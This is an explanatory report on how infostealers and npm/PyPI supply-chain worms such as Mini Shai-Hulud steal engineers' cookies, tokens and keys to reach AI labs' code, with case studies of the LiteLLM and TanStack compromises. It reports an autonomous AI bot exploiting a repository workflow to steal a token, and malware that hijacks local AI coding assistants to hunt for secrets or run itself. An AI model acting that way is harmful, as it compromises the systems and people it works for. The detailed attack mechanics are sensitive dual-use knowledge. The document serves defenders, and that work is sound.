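# Credential-stealing malware on employee devices as a route into AI labs' source code and model infrastructure

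## What infostealers are and how engineers' computers connect to an AI lab

An infostealer is malware that collects passwords, cookies, tokens and keys from a computer and sends them to an attacker. It can do this without damaging the computer. Most infostealers delete themselves after sending the data, according to Microsoft's *StealC and Amadey* (2026). The attacker then has working logins, which may give access to a bank account, a games account or an employer's internal systems.

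The last of these is the concern for AI labs, the companies that train large AI models. Their engineers work on laptops that stay logged in all day to internal chat, source code and the rented computers on which the labs train their models. In May 2026, malware of this kind, hidden in open-source software, reached OpenAI and the French lab Mistral AI. How much a thief can take this way depends on which credentials the laptop holds and what each one gives access to.

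### Passwords, tokens and the places where code lives

Security engineers use "secret" to mean any password, token, key or certificate that must stay private. People reuse passwords and type them into fake login pages, so companies add multi-factor login, which requires a second proof such as a code from a phone or a tap on a hardware key. Many companies also use single sign-on, where an employee logs in once to a central company account and that login gives access to the other services.

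To spare users from logging in again at every click, a website stores a session cookie in the browser after login. The browser sends this long string with each later request, which keeps the user logged in. NIST's *Session Management*, part of the US standards agency's digital identity guidelines, bases the continuity of a session on possession of such a secret. The website ordinarily checks only the string and does not verify the person again. GitHub, where many companies keep their code, typically marks a session for deletion after two weeks without activity, according to its documentation.

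An access token does a similar job for programs, letting its holder use a service as a given user or program, usually without a password. NIST cautions that a token can remain valid long after the user has left the application. An API key is an access token that a customer or developer pastes into a program so that the program can call a service. SSH keys come in pairs. The public half goes to the service, while the private half stays in a file on the laptop, and the laptop proves that it has the private half without sending it. Engineers who fetch code from GitHub on the command line use a token or an SSH key, since GitHub no longer accepts passwords there.

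The code sits in a repository, which stores source code and its full history. A password that someone pasted into a file and deleted a year later is still in that history. Much of the code a program needs comes from elsewhere, and developers download it in bundles ("packages") from a package registry, a public store such as npm for JavaScript or PyPI for Python. One package usually pulls in others, so an engineer who asks for a single package may install dozens she has never heard of.

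The build pipeline (CI/CD) is the automated system that tests, builds and releases software from the code in a repository. Because it runs unattended, it needs its own credentials. GitHub supplies pipelines with a built-in token that works only inside one repository. A pipeline that has to reach anything beyond that repository needs another credential, which would be much more useful to a thief.

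### Two families of infostealer

General-purpose stealers target the kinds of data found on an ordinary computer. According to Microsoft's analysis, StealC copies saved passwords and cookies from a wide range of browsers, and also targets cryptocurrency wallets, messaging programs, email accounts and the Steam games platform. It can also take a screenshot. Its developers rent it to customers, who get a tool for producing new copies of the malware and a web page for managing the stolen data. SecurityWeek reported that prices start at about $60 a month.

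The data stolen from one infected computer is called a stealer log, and these logs are sold. Microsoft puts the usual price at $10 to $50, with $100 or more for logs that contain bank or corporate accounts, and cites other researchers who found logs for as little as $2. Brokers buy logs in bulk, test which logins still work and resell the good ones to ransomware groups and other intruders. Some break-ins follow within two or three days of the theft, while other credentials go unused for months. The person who infected the computer may never have known or cared where its owner worked; a later buyer searches the logs for valuable employers.

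The second family, which includes Mini Shai-Hulud, the self-spreading stealer of the 2026 attacks, targets developers' machines and build pipelines. In *Stories from the SOC* (2025), Judd and Nahorney of the security company Expel described a close forerunner. The malware arrived inside an npm package and started during installation. It looked for keys to the three big cloud services, npm publishing tokens and GitHub tokens, and it ran a legitimate scanning tool over the user's whole home directory to find secrets in old code. Where it obtained cloud keys, it used them to query the company's online vaults and copy the secrets stored there, so it could steal credentials that had never been on the laptop.

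Unlike a typical rented stealer, it then uploaded the stolen data to public GitHub repositories, where anyone could read it, and used the stolen npm tokens to publish infected versions of the victim's own packages. Each infected developer could then pass the malware on to everyone who installed those packages.

The families overlap somewhat. *Signing in without actually signing in*, a study by Okta, which sells login systems, reports that newer general-purpose stealers contain rules for finding OpenAI and Anthropic API keys and the settings files of AI tools. An engineer's browser cookies are equally useful to a thief whichever family took them.

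Stealers aimed at developers are recent. On August 26, 2025, attackers published malicious versions of Nx, a popular set of build tools. These stayed on npm for four hours, searched users' machines for secrets and tried to use locally installed AI assistants to help, according to Strumpflohner's *S1ngularity*, written for the Nx team. The thieves then used stolen GitHub tokens to make thousands of private repositories public, according to Datadog Security Labs' *Learnings from recent npm compromises*. Unlike the Nx malware, Shai-Hulud, which appeared in September, spread by itself. CSA Singapore's *Ongoing Supply Chain Attack Involving npm Packages* (2025) counted over 180 compromised packages, and *Widespread Supply Chain Compromise Impacting npm Ecosystem* (2025), from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, counted over 500. The version that Judd and Nahorney analysed followed in November and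 affected more than 25,000 repositories. Mini Shai-Hulud reused the name and method in 2026, and SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Hit by TanStack Supply Chain Attack* attributes its May 11 wave to a criminal group called TeamPCP. A shared name is weak evidence that the same people were behind all of these.

### How common infections are

The *Global Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) from the security company Flashpoint counts 7.4 million infected devices and 1.7 billion stolen credentials worldwide in the first half of 2026, or roughly 230 credentials per device. Flashpoint monitors more than thirty stealer families and the markets, Telegram channels and specialised shops where criminals trade logs. The count therefore misses infections whose data never appeared where Flashpoint could see it, such as those whose logs the thief kept private.

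Most of those 230 credentials will be for shops, games and social media. Corporate logins matter more to an employer. Flare's *2026 State of Enterprise Infostealer Identity Exposure* (2026) covers 18.7 million logs that the company collected between January and November 2025. Nearly 14% of the logs from November contained credentials for a corporate sign-on system, up from about 6% in January 2024. Neither company singles out AI labs. Both work from stealer logs, so they probably miss most of what the developer stealers take.

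### An engineer's working day

Most of the public detail about how a lab's staff work concerns OpenAI, so the example here is an OpenAI engineer. The information about OpenAI's systems comes from former employees, press reports and the company's own statements. The credentials needed to access those systems are inferred from how such services normally work, and OpenAI may well have further checks that outsiders cannot see.

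An engineer opens her laptop, logs in through the company's single sign-on with a second factor, and starts with chat. A session cookie or stored token keeps her logged in to Slack. *Reflections on OpenAI* (calv.info), by an engineer who left in 2025 after about a year, describes a company that ran entirely on Slack; he received around ten emails in his whole time there. Five people familiar with OpenAI's practices told Reuters that the company had in the past kept much of its research documentation on Slack and GitHub (*OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say*, AsiaOne, 2026). OpenAI says it has since restricted access to sensitive work.

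Internal chat can itself be a target. Hollingworth (2024) reported in *2023 OpenAI hack revealed* that a hacker got into an internal OpenAI discussion forum in early 2023, though the forum was separate from the systems that host the company's AI.

Next she fetches the latest code, and her laptop presents an access token or an SSH key to get it. At many companies this would give her only the few repositories her team uses. OpenAI stores most of its code in a single very large repository, a "monorepo", and anybody with access to it could see the details of many projects unrelated to their work, according to AsiaOne. GitHub's permissions apply to a whole repository, so they cannot hide one folder from someone who may read the rest (Plumb, 2026, *Monorepos make coding agents more useful*). OpenAI responds that much of its most sensitive work sits in separate repositories under strict controls,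 and that the monorepo does not contain the model weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how a model behaves.

The engineer also has an AI assistant open while she writes code, and the assistant has logins too. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote in a post reproduced by Willison (2026) that many people at the company connect their ChatGPT to Slack. Such a connection uses a token that lets the assistant read, and sometimes write, on the employee's behalf. An attacker who takes over her ChatGPT session may therefore reach connected services without stealing the cookies or tokens for those services.

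An engineer needs no secret to install public packages but does need one to publish them, so an engineer who maintains open-source code may have a registry token on her disk. When she submits a change, the build pipeline tests it on the lab's own hardware, using the pipeline's own credentials. At OpenAI in 2025, these tests could take about half an hour on GPUs, the processors that labs also use for training, according to a recollection on calv.info. Her laptop does not normally hold the pipeline's secrets, but a token that lets her edit the pipeline's instructions also lets her use those secrets indirectly.

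In the afternoon she needs data from the cloud. OpenAI ran everything on Microsoft's Azure at the time of that account. She usually logs in through single sign-on again, and the cloud provider's command-line program then saves tokens on the laptop and renews them in the background. Some engineers also keep long-lived cloud keys in a settings file because a script once needed them. Her access depends on the role the company has given her. These credentials may open only one project's storage area, or they may open the databases, the stored files and the vault that holds the company's other secrets.

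The last system is the training cluster, the thousands of linked processors on which the lab trains a model. According to Lockwood's public notes on OpenAI's software, the company has disclosed that it used Kubernetes, a program that distributes work over many machines, on its large clusters. To start an experiment, an engineer typically uses either her cloud login or a certificate or token from a file on her laptop. This is the closest an engineer's ordinary work comes to the model's weights, but permission to start a job on a cluster need not include permission to read what other jobs have produced, let alone copy it outside the lab.

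If an engineer checks her work messages on the family PC at home, that machine then holds a session cookie for her employer but doesn't run the company's monitoring software. Microsoft singles out this case, in which a pirated program or a game cheat installs a cheap rented stealer and the resulting log contains credentials for a corporate network. A lab's credentials can therefore appear in a log that sells for $10 even if the lab has secured every laptop it owns.

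### Staff credentials and customer logins

Stolen logins for ChatGPT and Claude are on sale in large numbers. Usually, an infostealer took them from customers' computers, and they open those customers' accounts. An offer of such logins is easily mistaken for evidence that someone has broken into OpenAI or Anthropic.

Okta examined a batch of logs that a seller gave away on Telegram on August 2, 2026 as a free sample. It came from 5,871 infected machines in 162 countries. Okta's researchers found 561 Anthropic session tokens on 404 of the machines, or about 7%, and 164 of those tokens had not yet expired. They also found 2,937 encrypted login tokens, most of them from OpenAI, and 24 API keys for AI services that still worked. One of the victims had downloaded a doctored copy of a strategy game and lost a ChatGPT session with everything else. (Google tokens turned up on 4,144 machines, but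 these open a whole Google account and say little about the use of its AI.)

A thief can run up such customers' bills but does not gain access to the lab's code. Okta mentions an AI testing organisation that lost $600,000 in credits through one stolen API key.

In May 2026, malware infected two OpenAI employees' devices and reached internal repositories, but did not affect customers' passwords or API keys, according to OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026).

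Whether a stolen login leads into a lab depends on who owns the account. The website's name can mislead, because lab employees use their own companies' products. Plumb reported that researchers at the security startup Hacktron took over ChatGPT accounts in July 2026 by exploiting flaws in OpenAI's community forum and login system. One account belonged to an OpenAI employee who had connected Codex, the company's coding agent, to OpenAI's internal GitHub. The researchers used that account to propose a harmless change in the monorepo, then stopped and reported the flaws. They didn't use an infostealer, but a session cookie stolen from the same employee's browser would presumably have given a thief the same access, and it would have looked like any other ChatGPT login in a stealer log.

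## How the malware gets onto an engineer's computer

An infostealer has to run on an engineer's laptop before it can copy her tokens and cookies. In the 2026 attacks on developers, it was usually started by a package manager, the tool that downloads and installs packages from a registry. Some attacks used the code editor, and attackers still spread many ordinary infostealers by persuading people to install them.

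### Packages that run code when installed or used

An engineer rarely decides whether to trust a particular package, because she types a short command to set up a project and the package manager fetches every package the project needs, directly or indirectly. An npm package may include a script that runs during installation. Legitimate packages use these scripts for tasks such as compiling a component for her type of processor. The script runs with her permissions, so it can read any file she can. In an August 2026 attack that Microsoft analysed, the script started before the installation had finished, so no application test or conventional security check could begin before it.

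Attackers also use Python packages from PyPI. According to *Mini Shai-Hulud Is Back*, by the security company Mend, the poisoned npm packages of May 2026 ran their malware on installation, while a poisoned version of Mistral's Python package ran it on import, when a program loads the package. An engineer could install that version on Monday and lose her credentials on Thursday, when she first ran her program. A security tool that monitored only the installation would not have detected the malware running.

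Careful engineers sometimes read a package's source code on GitHub before they use it. This protects them less than it seems to, because the publisher uploads a separate copy to the registry, and the two copies may differ.

### LiteLLM, March 2026

LiteLLM is a Python library that sends requests to many companies' AI models through one interface, so a computer that runs it is likely to hold API keys for several of them. On March 24, 2026, at 10:39 UTC, attackers uploaded a malicious version to PyPI, and they uploaded a second soon after. PyPI quarantined both after about 40 minutes, according to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026). VPN Central's *LiteLLM PyPI breach exposed AI credentials* reported that researchers at Endor Labs and JFrog concluded the attackers had added the malicious code only to the copies on PyPI, and that it had never been in the public GitHub source.

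LiteLLM's maintainers believe the compromise began with Trivy, a security scanner that their build pipeline used. According to Integrity360, a security company, an autonomous AI bot called hackerbot-claw exploited a badly configured workflow in Trivy's repository in late February and stole a privileged GitHub token. On March 19, TeamPCP used access left over from that breach to distribute a version of Trivy that stole credentials. LiteLLM had not pinned Trivy to a specific version, so its pipeline ran the malicious one, and TeamPCP obtained the token LiteLLM used to publish to PyPI.

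People were not affected if they ran LiteLLM from its official Docker image, a ready-made bundle of the program and everything it needs. The image specifies an exact version of each dependency and did not use the poisoned packages. According to LiteLLM, the maintainers also checked the previous 20 versions and found no sign of tampering, and an outside firm, Veria Labs, reviewed that work.

### The TanStack attack of May 11, 2026

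TeamPCP could publish as LiteLLM because a reusable publishing token was available to LiteLLM's pipeline. npm's trusted publishing system lets projects avoid keeping such a token. While the release pipeline runs, GitHub issues it a short-lived identity token, which npm accepts as proof that the pipeline may publish. TanStack, a family of open-source libraries for building web applications, used this system. One of its packages has over 12.7 million downloads a week, according to Snyk's *TanStack npm packages compromised* (2026).

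The maintainer Tanner Linsley described the attack in TanStack's *Postmortem* (2026), which traeai reproduces. On May 10 the attacker made a personal copy of TanStack Router's public repository, known as a fork, and gave it an unrelated name so that it would not appear in searches for forks. Late that evening the attacker used a false identity that imitated Anthropic's Claude to add a script of about 30,000 lines.

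The next morning, at about 10:49 UTC, the attacker opened a pull request, a proposed change for a project's maintainers to merge. Anyone can open one. TanStack's main tests did not run on it because a maintainer had not yet approved them. But a smaller workflow, which measured the size of the finished packages, used a trigger that skips this approval and treats the job as the main repository's own. The workflow downloaded and built the attacker's code, and the build ran the malicious script.

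The script targeted the build cache, where pipelines store downloaded packages so that they need not fetch them again for every run. It planted altered files in the cache, and at 11:29 the workflow saved the 1.1-gigabyte cache under the label that the release pipeline would later look up. Snyk explains that the attacker could work out this label in advance from a public file. Two minutes after the save, the attacker overwrote the pull request with the project's current code so that it appeared to change nothing, then closed it and deleted the branch.

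Whoever wrote the size-measuring workflow saw some of the danger and tried to give the job read-only permissions. But GitHub saves caches with a separate internal credential that those permissions do not restrict, and this job shared its cache with the release pipeline. The security researcher Adnan Khan had described this kind of attack in 2024.

The poisoned cache stayed in place for nearly eight hours. At 19:15 a maintainer merged an unrelated fix, which started the release pipeline. The pipeline restored the cache, which ran the attacker's code inside a job that had permission to publish. The code read the memory of the program that ran the job, extracted the identity token and used it to upload packages straight to npm. The pipeline's own publishing step never ran, because the tests had failed. A second merge a minute later started another run, with the same result. The first uploads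 reached npm at 19:20:39 and the second batch at 19:26:14. Together they contained 84 malicious versions, two for each of 42 packages.

TanStack concludes that the attack needed all three weaknesses: the unsafe trigger, the shared cache and the token in memory. All three were already known. The attacker copied the memory-reading script from a March 2025 attack on tj-actions, a component that many GitHub pipelines used, and left in a comment crediting its source. The attacker didn't need a stored npm token because the pipeline could supply a new one. TanStack stresses that nobody stole an npm token, but this is true only of stored tokens.

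Outsiders noticed the malware before TanStack, which had no alarm of its own. The postmortem credits Ashish Kurmi of the security company StepSecurity with the discovery, along with a researcher who posted a full analysis at about 19:50 under the name carlini. According to Snyk, automated scanning had flagged all 84 versions within six minutes of publication. TanStack's maintainers began to respond at about 20:00. They could not withdraw most of the packages themselves, because npm does not allow this once other packages depend on them. They had to ask npm's security team to do it, which left the malware available to install for hours longer. Linsley thinks the failed tests were lucky, since an attacker who had left the tests working might have gone unnoticed for hours longer.

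TanStack has since removed the unsafe trigger, emptied its caches and pinned the outside components in its pipelines to specific versions, according to InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages*. It also considered accepting pull requests by invitation only, according to Masiero in *After cyberattacks*. That would be a large change, because open-source projects normally accept fixes from strangers.

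An engineer who installed one of the poisoned packages that evening would have seen little out of the ordinary. Each package contained a scrambled 2.3-megabyte file and listed an optional extra package at an address that seemed to belong to TanStack. OSV's *GHSA-g7cv-rxg3-hmpx* (2026), a copy of TanStack's official advisory, explains that GitHub serves a repository and its forks from the same place, so an address under TanStack's name could lead to the attacker's fork. npm fetched the extra package and ran its installation script, which started the malware and then deliberately reported a failure. Because the package was optional, npm silently discarded it and left no trace of it among the installed packages.

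Anyone who looked inside the download could have seen the tampering. Kurmi (2026), in *TeamPCP's Mini Shai-Hulud Is Back*, compared a clean and a poisoned version of one package and found that it had grown from 190 to 905 kilobytes. Few people would notice that during an installation, but a program that compares each new version with the last could easily flag it. Some engineers may have escaped because they happened to use Bun, an alternative to npm that does not run packages' installation scripts by default. Snyk concludes that installing with Bun would not have set off the malware through those scripts.

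### What a provenance attestation proves

The malicious packages also carried valid provenance attestations. An attestation is a signed record of which pipeline built a package and from which source. A pipeline gets one signed by presenting its identity token to a signing service, and the attacker had the token. The records accurately named TanStack's repository, its release workflow and its main branch.

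npm's built-in provenance reaches only Level 2 of SLSA, a standard for the security of software builds, according to SLSA (2026), although Kurmi and Snyk both described these attestations as "Build Level 3". Level 2 means that a hosted service runs the build and that users can verify who signed the record. Level 3 also requires isolation, so that one build cannot plant files in a cache that another build uses, change a later build's environment, or reach the secrets that sign the record. TanStack's pipeline failed on all three points. A Level 3 system would have stopped the attack at the cache, but the outsider's code would still have run in the first workflow, because SLSA does not cover how projects trigger their workflows.

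An attestation is good evidence against impostors, because someone who uploads a lookalike package from a different source cannot produce a record that names TanStack's pipeline. But it cannot establish that the pipeline ran only the code its owners intended. Silva writes in *Mini Shai-Hulud Is Back*, published by the security company Aikido, that provenance shows where a package was built but "does not prove the build was safe."

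Checking the attestations more strictly would not have helped either. A customer who required the right repository, workflow and branch would still have accepted all 84 versions, as SLSA acknowledges. Snyk's advice that projects restrict publishing to one named workflow and branch is sensible in general, but by TanStack's account the malicious uploads came from the workflow and branch that were supposed to publish.

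Both release runs failed, yet new packages appeared on npm while they were running. This mismatch was a better clue than anything in the attestation, but standard verification tools do not check whether a run succeeded. SLSA estimates that an alert on the mismatch would have exposed the attack within minutes. It also recommends that independent parties rebuild packages from the same source on their own machines. A clean rebuild would not have matched TanStack's poisoned packages, although the comparison is straightforward only for software that builds identically every time.

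On GitHub, a project currently reaches Level 3 by handing its build to a shared workflow that somebody else may control. This puts the signing secrets out of reach of the project's developers and of anyone who hijacks their pipeline, but everyone who uses the workflow then depends on the people who run it.

### How the worm spreads from one victim to the next

The attacker prepared the TanStack release by hand. Once those packages were out, the malware could publish more infected packages by itself, which is why researchers call it a worm.

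According to Kurmi, the worm searches an infected machine for an npm token, particularly one that can publish without a second login factor. It then queries the registry for every package that the token's owner maintains, inserts itself into each, raises the version number and publishes the result. Many projects accept small updates automatically, so the next person who sets up such a project may receive the infected version, and the cycle begins again. If the worm is running in a pipeline that uses trusted publishing, it exchanges the pipeline's identity token for permission to publish instead of using a stored token, as the attacker had done at TanStack.

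How far one infection spreads therefore depends on whose machine it is. A maintainer of popular packages can infect thousands of strangers, while an engineer who publishes nothing can lose all her credentials without infecting anyone through npm. npm listed seven maintainers for TanStack's packages, and Linsley points out that thieves could have done the same damage by stealing from any one of them.

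The worm also reached very small projects, including a login add-on from a publisher called BeProduct, which appeared in 18 malicious versions. Semgrep's *Children of Shai-Hulud* (2026) argues that the small victims were almost certainly developers whose build machines had installed a package from an earlier victim. Researchers disagree about how some of the larger victims were infected. Snyk says the worm spread to Mistral and to the automation company UiPath. Semgrep believes the same attackers hit UiPath in a parallel operation, and probably Mistral too, since the malware in Mistral's Python package was built quite differently from the npm worm.

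The trackers' totals for May are close but not identical:

- Snyk had recorded at least 170 affected packages by the end of May 11. Its later running list, *TanStack npm Supply Chain Compromise May 2026*, shows 172.
- Silva counted 169 npm packages and 373 malicious versions for Aikido, a figure that NewMaxx (2026), in *Mini Shai-Hulud May 11 Wave (CVE-2026-45321)*, dates to May 12.
- Mend counted 172 packages and 403 versions on npm and PyPI together over May 11 and 12.
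- Semgrep gave the same totals as Mend on May 12.

Aikido left out PyPI, which explains part of the gap. The lists were also still changing as researchers found new versions and registries removed old ones.

These are counts of packages, and nobody has published a reliable count of infected computers. Semgrep mentions more than 518 million cumulative downloads, but that figure evidently includes years of downloads of clean versions. Semgrep also found 359 GitHub repositories holding encrypted stolen credentials. The malware sent data to GitHub only when its other channels failed, so most stolen data would never have appeared there. TanStack's postmortem left open how many people downloaded the poisoned versions.

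Evidence besides the Shai-Hulud name points to TeamPCP's involvement. The security company Wiz attributed the May attacks to the group with high confidence, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Mini Shai-Hulud Hits TanStack npm Packages*. Snyk reports that researchers at the security team Unit 42 found the same distinctive scrambling code in the TanStack malware and in two attacks from April. After researchers found the Python stealer, someone replaced it on the attackers' server with a cheerful message signed by TeamPCP. Snyk does not attribute the Shai-Hulud attacks of September and November 2025 to the group.

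### The August 2026 wave

In August 2026, a variant of the same worm appeared in more than 400 npm packages from unrelated publishers, according to Microsoft. The packages included keyv, flat-cache and cache-manager, small libraries that programs use to store data temporarily and that are usually installed along with another tool.

The attack probably began more simply than the one on TanStack. Microsoft's evidence suggests that the attackers used stolen maintainer credentials, which let them publish directly. Many of the malicious versions had no matching change in the project's public source code. As with LiteLLM, someone reading the source would have found nothing wrong, but an automated comparison of the registry with the source history could have detected the mismatch. The worm could also publish through hijacked pipelines, and those packages could again carry valid provenance.

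On a laptop, the malware starts a separate copy of itself in the background that keeps running after the installation ends, so the engineer gets her command line back as usual. On a build machine, it stays inside the job, where it has access to the pipeline's secrets and publishing permission. It shuts down if the system's language is Russian. Microsoft does not name a group behind this wave.

### Code editors

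Engineers add extensions to their code editors to support particular languages and tools. Visual Studio Code (VS Code), one of the most popular editors, normally updates these extensions automatically. An extension has much the same access to the computer as the editor, so it can read the engineer's files and start other programs. If an attacker takes over an extension's publishing account, they can release a malicious update that installs without any action by the engineer. Any check she made when she first installed the extension covered only the older code. A malicious version of an extension called Nx Console was used in this way in a theft of code from GitHub.

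The Shai-Hulud worm exploits editors in another way, through the settings files that many projects store alongside their code. According to Semgrep, the May version used a stolen GitHub token to add files to every repository the victim could change. One of these files made Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, run the malware at the start of each session. Another made VS Code run it when someone opened the project's folder. A colleague who downloaded and opened the project could then become infected without installing any package. Microsoft found the same technique in August.

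Semgrep describes this as enough to infect any developer who opens an infected project. That is probably too strong, because VS Code asks whether the user trusts a new folder before it lets the folder's settings run programs. This prompt offers little protection inside a company, because an engineer has good reason to trust her employer's repository and will often have marked it as trusted months before the malicious files arrived.

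These files also make the infection harder to remove, because uninstalling the poisoned package leaves them in place. Snyk warns that an engineer may then reinfect her machine every time she opens her editor. People reviewing a proposed change can also easily miss the files, since reviewers tend to focus on the program's own code.

### Fake installers and advertisements

General-purpose infostealers more often depend on deception. For example, an engineer searches for a tool and clicks on an advertisement above the real result. The page looks like the tool's official site but offers a doctored installer. Some of these pages instead ask her to copy a command into her command line, which seems normal because many genuine developer tools are installed that way. The command downloads and runs the infostealer. If the real tool is installed as well, she has little reason to suspect anything.

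Web browsers and operating systems check downloaded applications for known malware and for a trusted signature. Criminals get around the malware check by changing their malware often. A pasted command can avoid the signature check, since the system may treat whatever the command runs as something the user chose to run. Multi-factor login does not help at this stage, because the engineer never types a password into the fake page.

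A company can limit infections on its own laptops by allowing only approved programs, though this is harder with engineers, who need to run new software more often than most employees. It can't control what runs on a family PC that an employee uses to check work messages.

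## What the malware steals and why it works without a password

An infostealer on an engineer's computer rarely has to wait for her to type a password, because the useful secrets are already on the disk. Each program tends to keep its secrets in the same place on every computer, so the stealer works through a list of these places and copies what it finds.

Recorded Future's *2025 Identity Threat Landscape Report* found an average of 87 stolen credentials per infected device in 2025, a mix of corporate, personal and cloud accounts. Flashpoint's totals for early 2026 imply about 230 per device. The two companies probably collect and count logs differently, so the gap is weak evidence that stealers now take more.

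### Passwords and cookies in the browser

A browser stores saved passwords and cookies in small databases in the user's profile folder. It encrypts them, but it has to decrypt them whenever the user visits a website, and malware running under the user's account can often get the same key. In 2024 Google introduced App-Bound Encryption, which is meant to let only Chrome unlock the data. Stealer developers quickly found ways around it, according to Okta. Microsoft has also observed Mac stealers taking secrets from the keychain, the Mac's built-in store for them.

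A saved password stays valid until someone changes it, which may take years, but it may not be enough to log in if the service also requires a second factor. A session cookie usually expires sooner. Banks often end a session after a few minutes, while some shops keep people logged in for months.

Most cookies in a stealer log only record preferences or track visitors, so they are worthless to a thief. The cookie for a company's single sign-on is usually the most valuable, since a thief can use it to get into many of the services behind that login.

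### Files of tokens and keys

Developers keep many of their tokens and keys in ordinary files. SSH keys are stored in a hidden folder in the user's home directory, and API keys are often stored in a project's settings file, usually in plain text. An SSH key works until someone removes its public half from the service. GitHub allows access tokens with no expiry date, although it deletes those unused for a year. A stolen GitHub token may let the thief copy private repositories, depending on its permissions.

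Cloud credentials can be permanent or temporary. A permanent Amazon Web Services (AWS) key works until someone disables it. The temporary credentials an engineer receives after single sign-on typically last one to twelve hours. A thief who also copies the refresh token, which the engineer's command-line program uses to renew those credentials, may keep access for much longer.

Some cloud credentials are for accounts used by programs, which cannot approve a login on a phone. Wiz's *Cloud Threat Highlights* describes an extortion gang it calls JINX-0163 that consistently targets these accounts. In some cases the gang used a single account with excessive permissions to obtain a full inventory of an organisation's secrets.

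General-purpose stealers pick up many of these keys. IntelFusions' *AWS keys top the secrets infostealers steal, Wiz finds* (2026) reports that AWS credentials made up 46% of the secrets Wiz analysed from infected machines. Google Cloud accounted for 13%, GitHub and similar tokens for roughly 10%, and AI platforms for about 5%, mostly OpenAI API keys. Three rented stealers, Lumma, RedLine and Vidar, caused 85.7% of the incidents. The percentages partly reflect how many people leave AWS keys on their computers, and they don't show how many of the keys still worked. But they suggest that a cheap stealer built to take games accounts and cryptocurrency can also take a company's cloud keys.

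### Password managers

A password manager keeps logins in an encrypted file, or vault, which the user opens with a master password. A thief who copies a locked vault still has to guess that password, and a long one can make this impractical. The vault is much less safe while it is in use, because malware may record the master password as the user types it or read the entries once the vault is unlocked.

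LastPass, which makes a password manager, lost data this way in 2022. By its own account, attackers broke into a senior engineer's home computer through a flaw in media software and installed a program that recorded keystrokes. They captured the master password after the engineer passed multi-factor login, then opened a corporate vault containing the keys to LastPass's cloud backups.

Passwords stored in a vault stay valid as long as any other passwords. Some people also use their password manager to generate the one-time codes for their second factor, so a thief who opens the vault gets both factors. Straiker, a security company, analysed a campaign that used fake Claude Code documentation as bait. The malware stole password vaults, browser credentials and API keys for AI tools.

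### AI coding assistants

AI coding assistants keep their own files on the engineer's computer, and stealers now collect these too. According to Rubín's *Infostealers Have Found a New Target*, written for the security company Gen, some assistants store an access token, so the user doesn't have to log in for every session, and a refresh token that can obtain new access tokens. How long a thief can use these tokens depends on the service.

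Many assistants can also connect to other systems through a common standard, the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Their MCP settings may include keys for databases, cloud services or source code. Rubín notes that stealing these settings does not automatically give an attacker access to everything the assistant can reach, because some connections use short-lived credentials or require the user to approve access.

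The same folders often hold the engineer's past conversations with the assistant. Developers paste in source code, error messages and sometimes a password or key, and they discuss unfinished work. At an AI lab, a stolen conversation about a failed training run could reveal unpublished research even if every token in the folder had expired or been revoked.

Several stealers already look for this material. Remus, which was hidden in the doctored strategy game in Okta's sample, collects data from Claude, Cursor and OpenCode. Amatera targets the assistants Cline and Continue. Over three months, Gen's Windows software detected these two stealers among tens of thousands of its users, though a detection does not mean the infection succeeded.

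Many stealers receive their list of targets from the attacker's server. When a new assistant becomes popular, the attacker may only have to add its folder to the list, and computers that are already infected can start sending its files.

Earlier versions of Aoki, a stealer that researchers first observed in 2026, concentrated on browsers, cryptocurrency wallets and password managers. *New Aoki Infostealer Targets AI Coding Assistant Credentials* (Coker, 2026) describes an October 15 report by the security company Symantec, which found that newer versions also took the files of AI assistants. The latest version collected Claude's settings file, cookies from the Claude desktop program and ChatGPT, and the settings of OpenAI's Codex. It also took AWS credentials and tokens for GitHub Copilot, Cursor, Gemini and several other assistants. Symantec did not know who was behind Aoki, but the many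 cryptocurrency wallets it targeted suggested a financial motive.

A week later, *Alerte, un nouvel infostealer s'intéresse grandement à vos comptes et sessions Claude* (Boero, 2026) covered a stealer that Check Point Research calls Aokigahara. It targets Claude, ChatGPT and GitHub Copilot sessions, along with cloud credentials and developers' secrets. This is probably the same malware, given the name and the similar targets.

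Symantec concludes from Aoki's development that criminals now value AI credentials as highly as payment cards and cryptocurrency wallets. The target list alone is weak evidence for this. If adding a folder takes almost no effort, as Rubín describes, a stealer's developer has reason to add it even if its contents seldom sell. Symantec's other point seems stronger. A thief can resell an AI key or use up its credit, as with a stolen card, but the key may also give access to its owner's other systems.

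### Why a copied cookie gets past multi-factor login

Multi-factor login protects the moment when someone logs in, and a stolen session cookie lets the thief skip that moment. The sequence for an engineer at a company with single sign-on is roughly this:

1. She enters her password on the company's login page and confirms the login with her phone or a hardware key.
2. The login service creates a session and sends her browser a cookie containing a long string that nobody could practically guess.
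3. Her browser sends the cookie with every later request. The service finds the matching session and lets her in without repeating the login.
4. The infostealer copies the cookie and sends it to an attacker.
5. The attacker loads the cookie into a browser on another computer and opens the same website. The service receives a string that it issued itself, finds the engineer's session and gives the attacker her access.

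Security researchers call step 5 replay. A stronger second factor does not prevent it. A hardware key is very good at defeating fake login pages because its response works only on the real website, but the cookie arrives after that exchange and is ordinary text that malware can copy.

With single sign-on, one stolen cookie can open the company's chat, documents and code, unless the company requires another check for particular applications. When the attacker opens another of the company's applications, it sends the browser to the login service to identify the user. The login service finds a valid session and identifies the user as the engineer, so the application starts a new session for the attacker.

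Some services use signed tokens instead of a string that they look up. A common format is the JSON web token, which contains the user's identity and permissions, usually an expiry time, and a signature. Any of the company's servers can check the signature without consulting a central list, so a server may keep accepting a stolen token until it expires, even after an administrator has ended the session. Services therefore often make these tokens valid for only a few minutes to an hour and also issue a longer-lived refresh token, which is much more useful to a thief because it can be used to get new tokens. Websites can block scripts on a page from reading cookies, but as Okta points out, this does not stop malware from copying them.

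API keys and SSH keys are even simpler. A program presents the key and gets access, usually without a second factor.

Replaying a stolen cookie sometimes fails. The cookie may have expired, or the user may have logged out, which on many websites cancels the session. A company can refuse connections from outside its network. Some services require the second factor again before a sensitive change, or flag a session that suddenly moves to another country. To avoid being flagged, criminals can use anti-detect browsers, which load stolen cookies and imitate the victim's computer, and proxies, which can make the connection appear to come from the victim's area. Logins tied to one device would make a copied cookie useless elsewhere, though few websites support them yet.

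### CircleCI and Snowflake

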